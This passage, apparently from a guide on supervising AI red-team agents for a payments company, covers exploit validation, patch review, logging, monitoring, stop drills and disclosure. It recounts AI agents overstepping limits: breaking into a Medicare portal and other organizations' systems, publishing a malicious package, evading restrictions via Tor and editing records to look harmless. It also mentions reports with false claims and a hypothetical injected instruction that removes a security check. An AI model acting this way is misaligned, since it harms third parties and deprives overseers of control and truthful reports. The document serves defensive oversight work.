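The reviewer starts by trying to make the flaw appear again on a clean copy. During a long run, the agent may have changed a setting or left a file behind, and the exploit may work only because of that change. The reviewer would:

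1. Restore the staging servers from a snapshot that predates the run.
2. Follow the agent's written steps exactly, without asking the agent for help.
3. Check the claimed effect, such as reading another merchant's invented record.
4. Repair or disable the suspected flaw and run the exploit again. If it still works, it depends on some other flaw.
5. List the account, settings and network position that an attacker would need, and check whether the live application offers them.

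The fourth step catches exploits that work through the wrong flaw, an error that is easy to miss. In mid-October 2026, OpenAI used the model it later released as GPT-6 Cyber to search for flaws in the Linux kernel. In an early run, the agents claimed 200 exploits that gave an ordinary user root access, or full control of the machine. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026), human reviewers found that 20 of these reached root through a different unknown flaw from the one the agent was assigned. A reviewer who checked only for root access would have passed all 20, and a developer who then fixed the named flaw would have left the real one open. OpenAI tightened the agents' instructions and added an independent check that each exploit uses the right flaw.

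The fifth step is to check whether the flaw is reachable in practice. For example, DirtyDecrypt, a kernel flaw that gives an ordinary user root access, affects only Linux distributions that enable one option, according to The Hacker News' *DirtyDecrypt PoC Released for Linux Kernel CVE-2026-31635 LPE Vulnerability* (2026). A flaw in the staging application may likewise be real but depend on a test page that the live application doesn't have.

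OpenAI's later, full run provides some of the best available figures on the quality of such findings. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* adds the number of flaws that were new. All the figures come from OpenAI.

| Measure | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws that agents could reproduce | 2,308 suspected flaws | 1,724 (74.7%) |
| Exploits that used the assigned flaw (early run) | 200 claimed root exploits | 180 (90%) |
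| Distinct flaws behind the working exploits | 1,169 root exploits | 948 |
| Exploitable flaws that were previously unknown | 948 flaws | 588 (62%) |

The first row shows that agents failed to reproduce about a quarter of the findings, but some of those may still be real flaws. A real flaw can fail to reproduce because, for instance, the test machine lacks a certain device. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* reports that mistaken analysis by the model caused only 3% of the failures, which would be about 18 of 584. The false-positive rate was therefore between 1% and 25%, depending on how many of the unexplained failures were real flaws.

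The payments team's own rate may fall outside that range. A kernel exploit either gives the user root access or doesn't, but whether something counts as a flaw in a payment application often depends on what the company meant to allow. For example, an agent might report that support staff can see merchants' bank details when they need those details for their job.

Agents also miss flaws. ETV Bharat reports that GPT-6 Cyber found 40.3% of the flaws in a web penetration testing benchmark, while GPT-6 Astra found 32%. If the agent finds nothing wrong with the page for changing a merchant's bank account, a human tester should still examine that page by hand.

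### Rating severity independently

To limit automation bias, the reviewer should rate a flaw before seeing the agent's rating. Many teams use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores flaws from 0 to 10 based on factors such as whether the attacker needs an account and how much damage is possible. If the reviewer and the agent disagree, for example about whether a flaw is medium or high, another tester can decide the rating.

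How urgent a flaw is for a particular company depends on more than its CVSS score. Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Flaws Exposed Before Fixes as Root Exploit Goes Public* describes six flaws that became public in October 2026. The two with the highest score, 9.0, were in ksmbd, a file-sharing server built into the Linux kernel. But the most immediate concern was a flaw rated 7.8, because a working exploit for it was already public. The security company Sysdig advised defenders to set priorities by the components they run rather than by CVSS score.

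Two of OpenAI's internal tests bear on how well models rate and report flaws. In one, OpenAI gave models the current release of an open-source project and scored them on the severity of the new flaws they found and the accuracy and quality of their write-ups. GPT-5.6-Cyber scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol. In the other, models searched code that contained a known vulnerability and earned points for severe findings, a working proof and a good report. GPT-5.6-Cyber scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, apparently because its reports were sometimes shorter. Short reports take longer to review because the reviewer has to reconstruct the missing steps.

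Neither test measures how often a model's severity rating matches a human expert's. In the Linux project, security researchers reviewed every proposed rating before it went to the kernel's maintainers, but the published accounts don't give the number they changed. Mozilla itself classified the 81 new Firefox flaws as high severity. People also misjudge severity. ETV Bharat reports that GPT-6 Cyber identified 30 known Firefox issues that were more severe than earlier reports had indicated.

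The payments team can collect its own evidence by recording the agent's and the reviewer's ratings for every finding. Forty findings would be enough to expose a serious problem but not to prove that the agent is reliable. Even if the two agreed on all 40, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as about 7%.

### Testing a patch

A patch can leave part of a flaw open. The Linux flaw with the public exploit in October was in code that an earlier patch, for a group of flaws known as Dirty Frag, had missed. A repair can also break something people need. While waiting for complete patches for Dirty Frag and a related flaw, administrators could protect their machines by disabling certain kernel modules. iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure* reports that this also stopped IPsec, which secures network traffic, and a distributed file system.

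For each patch, the payments engineers and a tester would work together, so that the engineers don't need a copy of the exploit:

1. The tester runs the exploit on an unpatched copy to confirm that it still works there.
2. The engineers apply the patch and change nothing else.
3. The tester runs the same exploit again. It should fail because the application rejects the attack, not because the server has crashed.
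4. The tester tries variations, such as the same input on a similar page.
5. The engineers run the application's normal test suite, then make ordinary purchases and refunds.
6. An engineer who knows the code reads every changed line, including any changes to the tests.

The last step is necessary because a harmful patch can pass the other five. Suppose the fraudster's hidden message leads the patching agent to remove the confirmation required to change a bank account. An exploit against the confirmation would then fail because the confirmation no longer exists. The test suite would pass if nobody had written a test for the confirmation, or if the agent had deleted the test. An engineer reading the change would see that it removed a security check.

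OpenAI's agents wrote a patch for each of the 948 Linux flaws. According to TechRadar, OpenAI gave the model the relevant source code and told it to run static checks (automated checks that don't run the code), follow the practices of nearby code and look for variants of the flaw that the patch might miss. Security researchers then reviewed every patch. The accounts of the project do not give the number of patches that researchers rejected or maintainers had to rewrite, so it is unclear how many of the 948 were correct.

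ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* reports OpenAI's view that automated patch generation is now "essential" to keep up with the rate at which vulnerabilities are discovered. Automation may be essential for writing patches, but each patch still needs testing on the software it will change. The payments company should also install each patch on a small part of its live service first and keep the previous version ready to restore.

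### Comparing the report with the logs

Even when an exploit works, the agent's report may contain false claims like those Claude made in the GTG-1002 campaign. The reviewer should check the report against records from outside the agent, such as those kept by the firewall, the credential broker and the launcher that holds exploits for approval.

The reviewer has to compare the report and the log in both directions, first looking for a log entry to support each claim about what the agent tested, changed or verified, then reading the log for actions that the report leaves out. Suppose the agent reports that it used two test accounts and deleted its temporary files. The log may confirm both claims but also contain a login with a credential that the agent found on the server. A reviewer who checked only the report's claims would miss that login, which broke the January authorization unless the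 red team lead had approved it in writing.

Reading every log line for 1,000 runs would take too long. The team can have software flag new destinations, unfamiliar accounts and failed connections, and have a person check the full record of every run that produced an exploit. A reviewer should also check a few randomly chosen runs with no reported findings, because an agent may have left its scope without reporting a finding.

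### Storing and deleting working exploits

A working exploit is as useful to an attacker as to the red team until the company installs a patch. If the flaw is in widely used software, the exploit stays useful for longer because other organizations will patch later. In October, the support company TuxCare used the public Linux exploit to get root access on nine versions of four distributions. Ten exploitation techniques from OpenAI's Linux project were new to its researchers and to outside experts, and OpenAI withheld the details.

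The payments team should list who may hold each exploit. Usually only the tester who ran the agent, the reviewer and the red team lead need to be listed. The exploit stays in the team's encrypted folder and out of email, chat and the engineers' bug tracker. The bug report can describe the flaw and give the exploit's number, so an engineer who needs a demonstration can ask for one.

The January authorization sets February 22 as the deletion date for working copies. The team has to delete the exploit from the folder, the agent's virtual machine, the spare server and any snapshots. The provider may also hold a copy, depending on its data-retention terms. If a flaw is still open on February 22, the chief technology officer can extend the date only for that flaw's exploit.

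Deleting an exploit makes it harder to check whether a later update has reopened the flaw. Engineers can address this by adding a small test to their suite that sends the dangerous input and checks that the application rejects it. The test doesn't need the parts of the exploit that steal data or take control.

### Reporting flaws in other people's software

If the agent finds a flaw in an open-source library that the payment application uses, the company can protect its own copy, but only the library's maintainers can repair it for everyone. Under coordinated disclosure, a finder reports a flaw privately to the people who can fix it and withholds the details until a fix is available or an agreed date arrives, a period called an embargo.

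The red team lead should first check whether the latest version still has the flaw. When the security firm Zellic reported DirtyDecrypt in May, the maintainers replied that they had already patched it. Duplicates are common. Of the 948 Linux flaws for which OpenAI had exploits, 360 were not new. Maintainers had already patched 61 of these by the end of the analysis, and people were publicly reporting and discussing the other 299.

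The report should go to the project's private security address. In October, Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, which reports vulnerabilities to software makers, sent six reports to public mailing lists, seemingly by mistake, according to Phoronix's *Several Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities Accidentally Posted To Public Kernel Mailing List*. Some of the flaws had no released fix. OpenAI's reports to Mozilla are a good model for what a report should contain, since they included evidence, proposed patches and tests that Mozilla could rerun.

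An embargo can also end early without anyone making such a mistake. Hyunwoo Kim, who reported Dirty Frag, had agreed to keep it secret until May 12. On May 5, developers added a fix for part of it to the public Linux code. Another researcher, who didn't know about the embargo, read the fix, worked out the flaw and published an exploit. Kim then released the details on May 7, before full patches were ready. The other researcher told iTnews that they had not used AI, but models could make this kind of work much more common. OpenAI expects that even less capable models may be able to write exploits for disclosed flaws.

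Some open-source developers doubt that embargoes are still worthwhile. Jeremy Stanley of the Open Infrastructure Foundation wrote that he was tempted to assume that others could easily find any flaw a language model had found, and to stop handling such flaws in secret. He also thought that developers shouldn't use language models to write patches for flaws under embargo. Another developer, Greg Dahlman, replied that embargoes last 14 days at most, which is too short for a model to learn about a flaw in training and reveal it to others. Dahlman thought it was a bigger problem that models have greatly reduced the work of finding and reporting flaws, but have not reduced the work of fixing them as much.

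The duplicates in OpenAI's results support Stanley's point about parallel discovery. But the payments team should still report privately, because even a few days of secrecy give maintainers time to prepare a fix. Rather than rely on the embargo, the team should also protect its own application immediately, perhaps by turning off the affected feature.

### What maintainers have to read

Linux developers now fix nearly 2,000 kernel vulnerabilities in each release, up from about 500, according to a chart by the kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman described in TechSpot (2026). More fixes make Linux safer, but someone has to read each report, check the patch and release it. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), which introduces a program to help open-source maintainers, acknowledges that many maintainers have to sort through more reports in the same limited time. In that program, security engineers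 review the findings before passing them on.

OpenAI's Linux project shows how quickly agents can create work for human reviewers. Agents found 2,308 suspected flaws within 12 hours and reproduced 1,724 of them in another 30 hours. With the same system, GPT-5.6 Sol had exploited 166 flaws, and GPT-6 Cyber exploited more than five times as many. OpenAI said the first list was too long for its researchers to check by hand, so agents reproduced the flaws and grouped the duplicates before people reviewed the exploits and patches.

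Even after that sorting, spending 90 minutes reviewing one exploit for each of the 948 flaws would take 1,422 hours. OpenAI completed the whole scan and its manual analysis in ten days, and reviewing the exploits in that time would take about 18 people working eight hours a day. OpenAI must have used a large team or spent less time on each exploit.

By November 5, OpenAI had disclosed 304 critical findings to maintainers, with proposed patches. It started with the most serious flaws at the Linux community's suggestion. Press accounts differ on some details. ITPro gives 1,726 reproduced flaws, although 1,724 fits the 74.7% rate that Help Net Security reports. The Vanguard USA, relaying CyberScoop, wrote that the owners had patched everything, but ETV Bharat reported that other fixes were still in progress. In his November 8 update, Linux creator Linus Torvalds was cautiously hopeful about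 the backlog, writing that fixes were now arriving faster than new reports, which "sounds lovely if true".

### Forty findings in the payments test

The payments team faces the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose its agents have produced 40 candidate findings by Friday, January 15. At 90 minutes each, review takes 40 × 1.5 = 60 hours. If all six testers spend two hours a day on it during the second week, they have 6 × 2 × 5 = 60 hours, just enough to finish on January 22. At 18 two-minute requests an hour, approving exploits would take the team another 5.4 hours a day.

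The team shouldn't order the findings by the agent's severity ratings, since a serious flaw with a low rating would then wait until Friday. A tester can instead group obvious duplicates and sort the rest by what an attacker would need and could gain:

| Order | Candidate findings | Number | Hours | Finished by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An attacker without an account could reach money or data | 4 | 6 | Monday |
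| 2 | One merchant could reach another's money or data | 10 | 15 | Tuesday |
| 3 | The attacker would need an employee's account | 14 | 21 | Thursday |
| 4 | Little apparent effect | 12 | 18 | Friday |

The agent's descriptions still influence this order, so on Monday the reviewers should review two findings chosen at random from the last group. If either proves serious, the team should sort that group again. A reviewer who confirms a flaw in the first group should tell the payments engineers the same day if the live application shares the affected code.

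The schedule has no slack. If the testers have only 30 hours, they can fully review 20 findings. They should keep the other 20 and mark them as unconfirmed, rather than spend 45 minutes on each of the 40. Reviewers can save time by writing shorter explanations or by giving a minor flaw a rough rating instead of an exact score. They should not send any finding to the engineers as confirmed until someone has reproduced it on a clean copy, verified that the exploit uses the named flaw and that an attacker could reach it, rated the flaw independently, and compared the report with the logs.

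The 60 hours don't cover patches, which the engineers may not finish until February. Retesting means running exploits after the authorization has expired, so the chief technology officer has to approve new dates for it. The company should not install any patch until it has passed the exploit test and the normal test suite, and an engineer has read the changes.

With 12 hours of review a day, the team can check eight findings. If the agents keep producing more than eight a day in the second week, the red team lead should pause the scanning agent until the reviewers catch up.

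## Monitoring, stopping and withdrawing access

The payments company's reviewers may not read an agent's record until days after a run. If the agent leaves its scope, someone has to notice while it is still working and be able to shut it down.

### What to record

Ordinary security logs show that a program started or tried to open a connection, but they rarely show why. OpenAI therefore collects additional records when its own staff use Codex, including their prompts, approval decisions and the results of tool calls. If an alert reports unusual behavior, a second AI agent reads these records and helps the security team decide whether the behavior was expected, a harmless mistake or something serious.

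The payments team needs five kinds of record:

| Record | What it shows | Where to collect it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and responses | What the tester asked for and how the agent explained its actions | The program that calls the model, outside the sandbox |
| Tool calls and results | What the agent did, in order | The same program |
| Network connections, allowed and blocked | What the agent reached or tried to reach | The firewall |
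| Approvals | Who allowed which version of an exploit, and when | The launcher that holds exploits for approval |
| Credentials used | Which account acted on which system | The credential broker and the targets' login records |

Every log entry should include the time and the run number, so that an investigator can match a blocked connection to the command that caused it. The log should record an identifier for each credential rather than the password or key itself, which anyone who stole the log could use.

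The agent's account must not have access to the network log. The validation agent may gain administrator rights on a staging server, as intended, and could then delete that server's logs. In AISI's July evaluation, an agent edited its earlier activity on GitHub to look harmless after someone challenged it. The payments company's firewall should immediately send each log entry to storage that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to existing ones, under an account that neither the agent nor the testers can use.

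### What the provider and the customer can see

A provider sees requests from many customers, so it can notice that several accounts are working on parts of the same attack. But it rarely knows what a customer's signed authorization covers. If the payments agent attacks 192.0.2.21, the provider can't tell whether that server is in scope unless the team includes the authorization in the prompt. Even then, an attacker could include a forged one.

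Even with the authorization and the firewall log, the payments company could easily miss a stolen key, because a thief who uses it from another machine sends nothing through the company's sandbox. To catch this, the network monitoring team can compare the provider's activity records each day with the red team's list of runs. A request at 3 a.m. that matches no run suggests someone else has the key.

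### Monitoring confidential work

Provider monitoring works best when the provider keeps the customer's data, but some customers can't allow that. A red team's prompts may describe unpatched vulnerabilities, and an incident responder's prompts may contain personal records.

Most participants in Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program have to accept data retention. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported a 30-day period for business customers using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Exempt organizations can have zero data retention, where the provider keeps no prompts or outputs, but only for internal work. Anthropic also plans Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which would let eligible organizations keep the data in cloud infrastructure they control.

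Anthropic's program requires by default that people can review what its automated systems flag. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers models from several developers, doesn't yet support this, so only organizations with a retention exemption can use the program there. Other organizations on Amazon's cloud can apply through Claude Platform on AWS, a separate service that offers all three tiers.

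OpenAI's approval for Daybreak doesn't include zero data retention. A customer has to request it separately for the particular API organization and endpoint (the part of the API that a program calls). Some API features may still store data they need to work, according to OpenAI's developer documentation.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that its existing safety systems for these customers judge each interaction separately. They can therefore miss an attack that someone has split into harmless-looking requests. The company's answer is Private Safety Processing, which OpenAI generally requires for GPT-6 Cyber API projects with zero data retention. It works as follows:

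1. The content stays on infrastructure that the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing a version that uses its own storage, with encryption keys that only the customer holds.
2. Automated systems look for signs of misuse across related interactions.
3. OpenAI receives the category and severity of an alert, but not the content. The customer receives the full alert.
4. The customer investigates using its own records and can choose to share content with OpenAI, for example to appeal a decision.

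This protects confidential work but relies on the customer to investigate honestly. If the customer is the attacker, or a thief controls its account, the full alert may go to the wrong person. OpenAI's staff can't read the content to check, though they can still act on the alert's category and severity. An honest red team's exploits may also look like misuse until someone explains them. The payments company should send these alerts to its network monitoring team, so that the testers don't investigate themselves.

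For the January test, ordinary retention would be simpler because the customer records are invented. The company would still have to accept that its provider holds descriptions of unpatched flaws for several weeks.

### How long detection took

In three cases from 2026, agents acted outside their limits for days or months before anyone noticed.

| Case | Activity began | Detected | Delay | Method |
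|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's evaluation | July 25 | July 28 | About 3 days | General network monitoring |
| OpenAI's agent in the Medicare portal | June 18 | August 11 | 54 days | Search of past runs |
| Anthropic's models in Irregular's exercises | April, for the earliest | July 23–24 | About 12 to 16 weeks | Search of past runs |

On the morning of July 28, AISI's monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found its malicious code change on GitHub. AISI ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

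The activity had been going on for about three days before it was detected. An agent that makes 60 tool calls an hour would make 4,320 in that time and another 60 in the hour it takes to contain it. Detecting it a day earlier would have prevented 1,440 calls, compared with 50 for containing it in ten minutes instead of an hour.

AISI was also fortunate that the agent used Tor to get around some of GitHub's network restrictions. The same activity over an ordinary connection might not have triggered an alert, because AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. It is now adding monitoring that can flag or block out-of-scope actions as they happen.

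Anthropic had evidence of its models' break-ins for months before anyone looked for it. It began its search on July 23, stopped all cyber evaluations that day and identified the three incidents by the next day. Anthropic acknowledges that real-time monitoring would have helped expose the problem sooner, and that it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. For the payments team, an automated search of each day's runs could cut such a delay from months to about a day, if the software recognizes the behavior.

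The team shouldn't count on an affected organization to alert it. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had noticed the break-in. PyPI's security systems automatically removed Mythos 5's malicious package, but only after other people's systems had run it.

Logs also need to be kept long enough to cover these delays. A company that deleted them after 30 days would have lost evidence in both of the cases found by searching past runs. The payments company could keep its network, approval and credential records for a year. Prompts and tool results need more protection because they may contain working exploits, so the company should encrypt them and restrict who can read them. The team deletes its working copies on February 22, but the company should set a separate deletion date for the logged copies.

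### The Medicare portal case

In June 2026, OpenAI gave an agent a research question about public spending on medicines as part of an internal evaluation. The agent ran without a public model's usual safeguards. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament.

The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, at about 4 to 5 a.m. on June 19 in eastern Australia (still June 18 in the United States).

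According to OpenAI, the agent found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, retrieved non-public statistics, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI's review found no evidence that it had accessed patient records or credentials, deleted data, or kept a way back in.

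TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that OpenAI discovered the breach on August 11 while reviewing its models' past activity. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at 2:42 a.m. on September 10, Australian time, to notify it of the breach. TechRadar counts 84 days between the breach and the notice, but measured in one time zone, the gap was just under 83 days. About 54 of those days passed before OpenAI found the breach, and about 29 passed afterwards.

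The email then went unread for another day and a half. OpenAI had sent it to an inbox for security tip-offs from the public, and Services Australia's staff checked that inbox once a day. They found the email at 2:12 p.m. on Friday, September 11, and began validating the report on Monday. On Tuesday, September 15, they confirmed the vulnerability and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email.

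Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach on September 24 and criticized OpenAI's delay. He said the investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents*. Checking helps avoid wasting the recipient's time with a wrong report, but OpenAI could have sent a short warning in August and corrected it later, which would have given Services Australia another month to fix the vulnerability. The inbox OpenAI chose also made an intrusion by its own agent look like an ordinary vulnerability tip.

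Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee in October that the company's response had not been good enough. He said OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unexpected internet activity (Infobae, *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir*, 2026). Kwon said this change let OpenAI notify New South Wales of another unauthorized access within 48 hours. At the same hearing, Anthropic said it had searched hundreds of millions of conversation records and found no similar cases on Australian sites.

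Both companies acknowledged that reporting such breaches was voluntary and said they would welcome a law requiring it. In November the Australian government agreed to make reporting mandatory, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, and it plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

### Triggers for the payments test

The monitoring team needs more detailed instructions than the stop conditions in the January authorization, because some warnings call for a pause rather than a full stop.

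| What the monitoring team sees | Response |
|---|---|
| The firewall blocks a connection to an unlisted address | Pause that run until someone has read its record |
| A connection to an unlisted address succeeds | Stop everything |
| Any other stop condition in the authorization occurs | Stop everything |
| An agent uses a credential that nobody issued or approved for the test | Stop everything |
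| The provider's records show a request that matches no run | Revoke the credential immediately, then stop everything |
| Log entries stop arriving while an agent is working | Pause all runs until the log is working |
| An agent is active after 18:00 | End the run and look for scheduled tasks |
| The provider sends a safety alert | Pause the run concerned and investigate |

Any tester or member of the monitoring team should be able to order a full stop without asking a manager. The team may lose an afternoon of testing to a false alarm, but that is much less serious than leaving an agent running on another company's server.

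### How to stop

AISI's response is a useful model. It ended the runs, disabled internal access to the most capable models, isolated the machines, searched the transcripts, and worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind. The payments company could use this order:

1. **Halt the agents.** Suspend their virtual machines and prevent new runs from starting. The team normally deletes each machine after a run, so it has to turn off automatic deletion or it will destroy evidence.
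2. **Cut egress.** Close all outside connections from the sandbox, the package mirror and the staging servers at the separate firewall. An exploit or scheduled task on a staging server can keep running after the agent has stopped.
3. **Revoke credentials.** Disable the agents' accounts with the model provider, the test accounts, and any credential an agent found or created. Ask the owner to revoke any that belong to someone else. Turning off Daybreak for an API project can take about 15 minutes, so it can't replace the first two steps.
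4. **Preserve the logs.** Copy them to read-only storage, suspend routine deletion and ask the provider to keep its records. With zero data retention, the company may hold the only copy of the prompts.
5. **Find and remove what the agents left outside.** Search all runs, not only the one that raised the alarm, for accounts, uploaded files, messages and published code. Save a copy as evidence before removing anything. If an agent left a file on another organization's server, ask the owner to remove it, because going back in would be another unauthorized access.
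6. **Notify the owners.** Telephone a security contact at each affected organization and follow up in writing. Explain that the company's agent caused the incident, when it happened, what the agent reached and what remains unknown. Tell the provider as well.
7. **Decide who may restart.** The chief technology officer signed the authorization and should make this decision, after the team has identified the cause and the platform engineer has repeated the full boundary test.

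The team should start notifying others as soon as it knows whom to call, even if it is still searching for anything left behind. AISI contained its incident in an hour, but told OpenAI about GPT-5.6 Sol's part in it only on August 3, six days after the alert. The next day, OpenAI promised to review its approach to outside testing, including stop conditions and incident notification. It discovered the Medicare breach a week later, and still took a month to notify Services Australia.

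Restarting in a hurry can repeat the incident, as OpenAI found when it resumed testing with its rebuilt package mirror. The payments team should continue testing by hand if it can't explain how an agent escaped.

### A timed drill

The company can practice on Friday, January 8, after the boundary test. The platform engineer temporarily allows the sandbox to contact the company's own outside server, then runs a harmless script that connects to it. The monitoring team knows there will be a drill that day but not when, so the drill also shows whether its staff will report a strange connection or dismiss it as part of the test.

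The clock starts when the script connects. Reasonable targets would be:

| Minutes after the connection | What should be complete |
|---|---|
| 5 | A person has seen the alert and ordered a full stop |
| 10 | Every virtual machine is suspended |
| 15 | Both firewalls block all outside traffic |
| 30 | Old credentials no longer work when the engineer tries them |
| 60 | A copy of the logs is in read-only storage |
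| 120 | A colleague playing the affected supplier has received a telephone call and a written notice |

At its cap of five requests a second, the scanning agent could send 4,500 requests in the first 15 minutes. If the drill takes 50 minutes to reach that point because the only employee who can change the separate firewall is at lunch, the agent could have sent 15,000 requests by then. The company should then give a second person the necessary access and repeat the drill before Monday. The engineer also has to remove the temporary connection and run the boundary test again.

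### Routine withdrawal and renewal

Most access should end without an incident. The role settings won't remove the six testers' access when the test ends, so the payments company needs an expiry date in its calendar and a named administrator to remove any access that nobody has renewed.

When a tester leaves the red team, the administrator should remove the tester's access the same day. At OpenAI, an employee can receive a role directly or through a group, so removing one assignment may leave the other in place. The administrator should also end the tester's open sessions and replace any key the tester could have copied. The administrator can then check that the removal worked by trying to use the old access.

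Changes by the provider can also alter what an approval covers. For example, a defensive team on Daybreak Blue that upgrades from GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.2 Sol loses its reduced refusals, so the new model could refuse tasks that the old one performed.

A new approval can also loosen access for other employees in the workspace. According to OpenAI, employees with only Daybreak Blue can get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Astra if their workspace has Daybreak Red approval. When the payments company's red team gains Daybreak Red, the company's incident responders could get fewer refusals from that model even if their own roles stay the same. Administrators should recheck every group's access after a new approval.

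OpenAI will remove the API model gpt-5.5-cyber-preview on February 1, 2027, so teams still using it will have to switch to another model by then. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. This is another reason to keep a second model ready for emergencies.

The company should also require new internal approval when the model, tools or scope change. A new model may behave differently at the same boundary, so the team should first watch it closely on a few runs. A new tool may open another way past the boundary, so the platform engineer has to repeat the boundary test before the agent uses it. A new target needs the chief technology officer's signature, even if the team adds it on the last day of the test.
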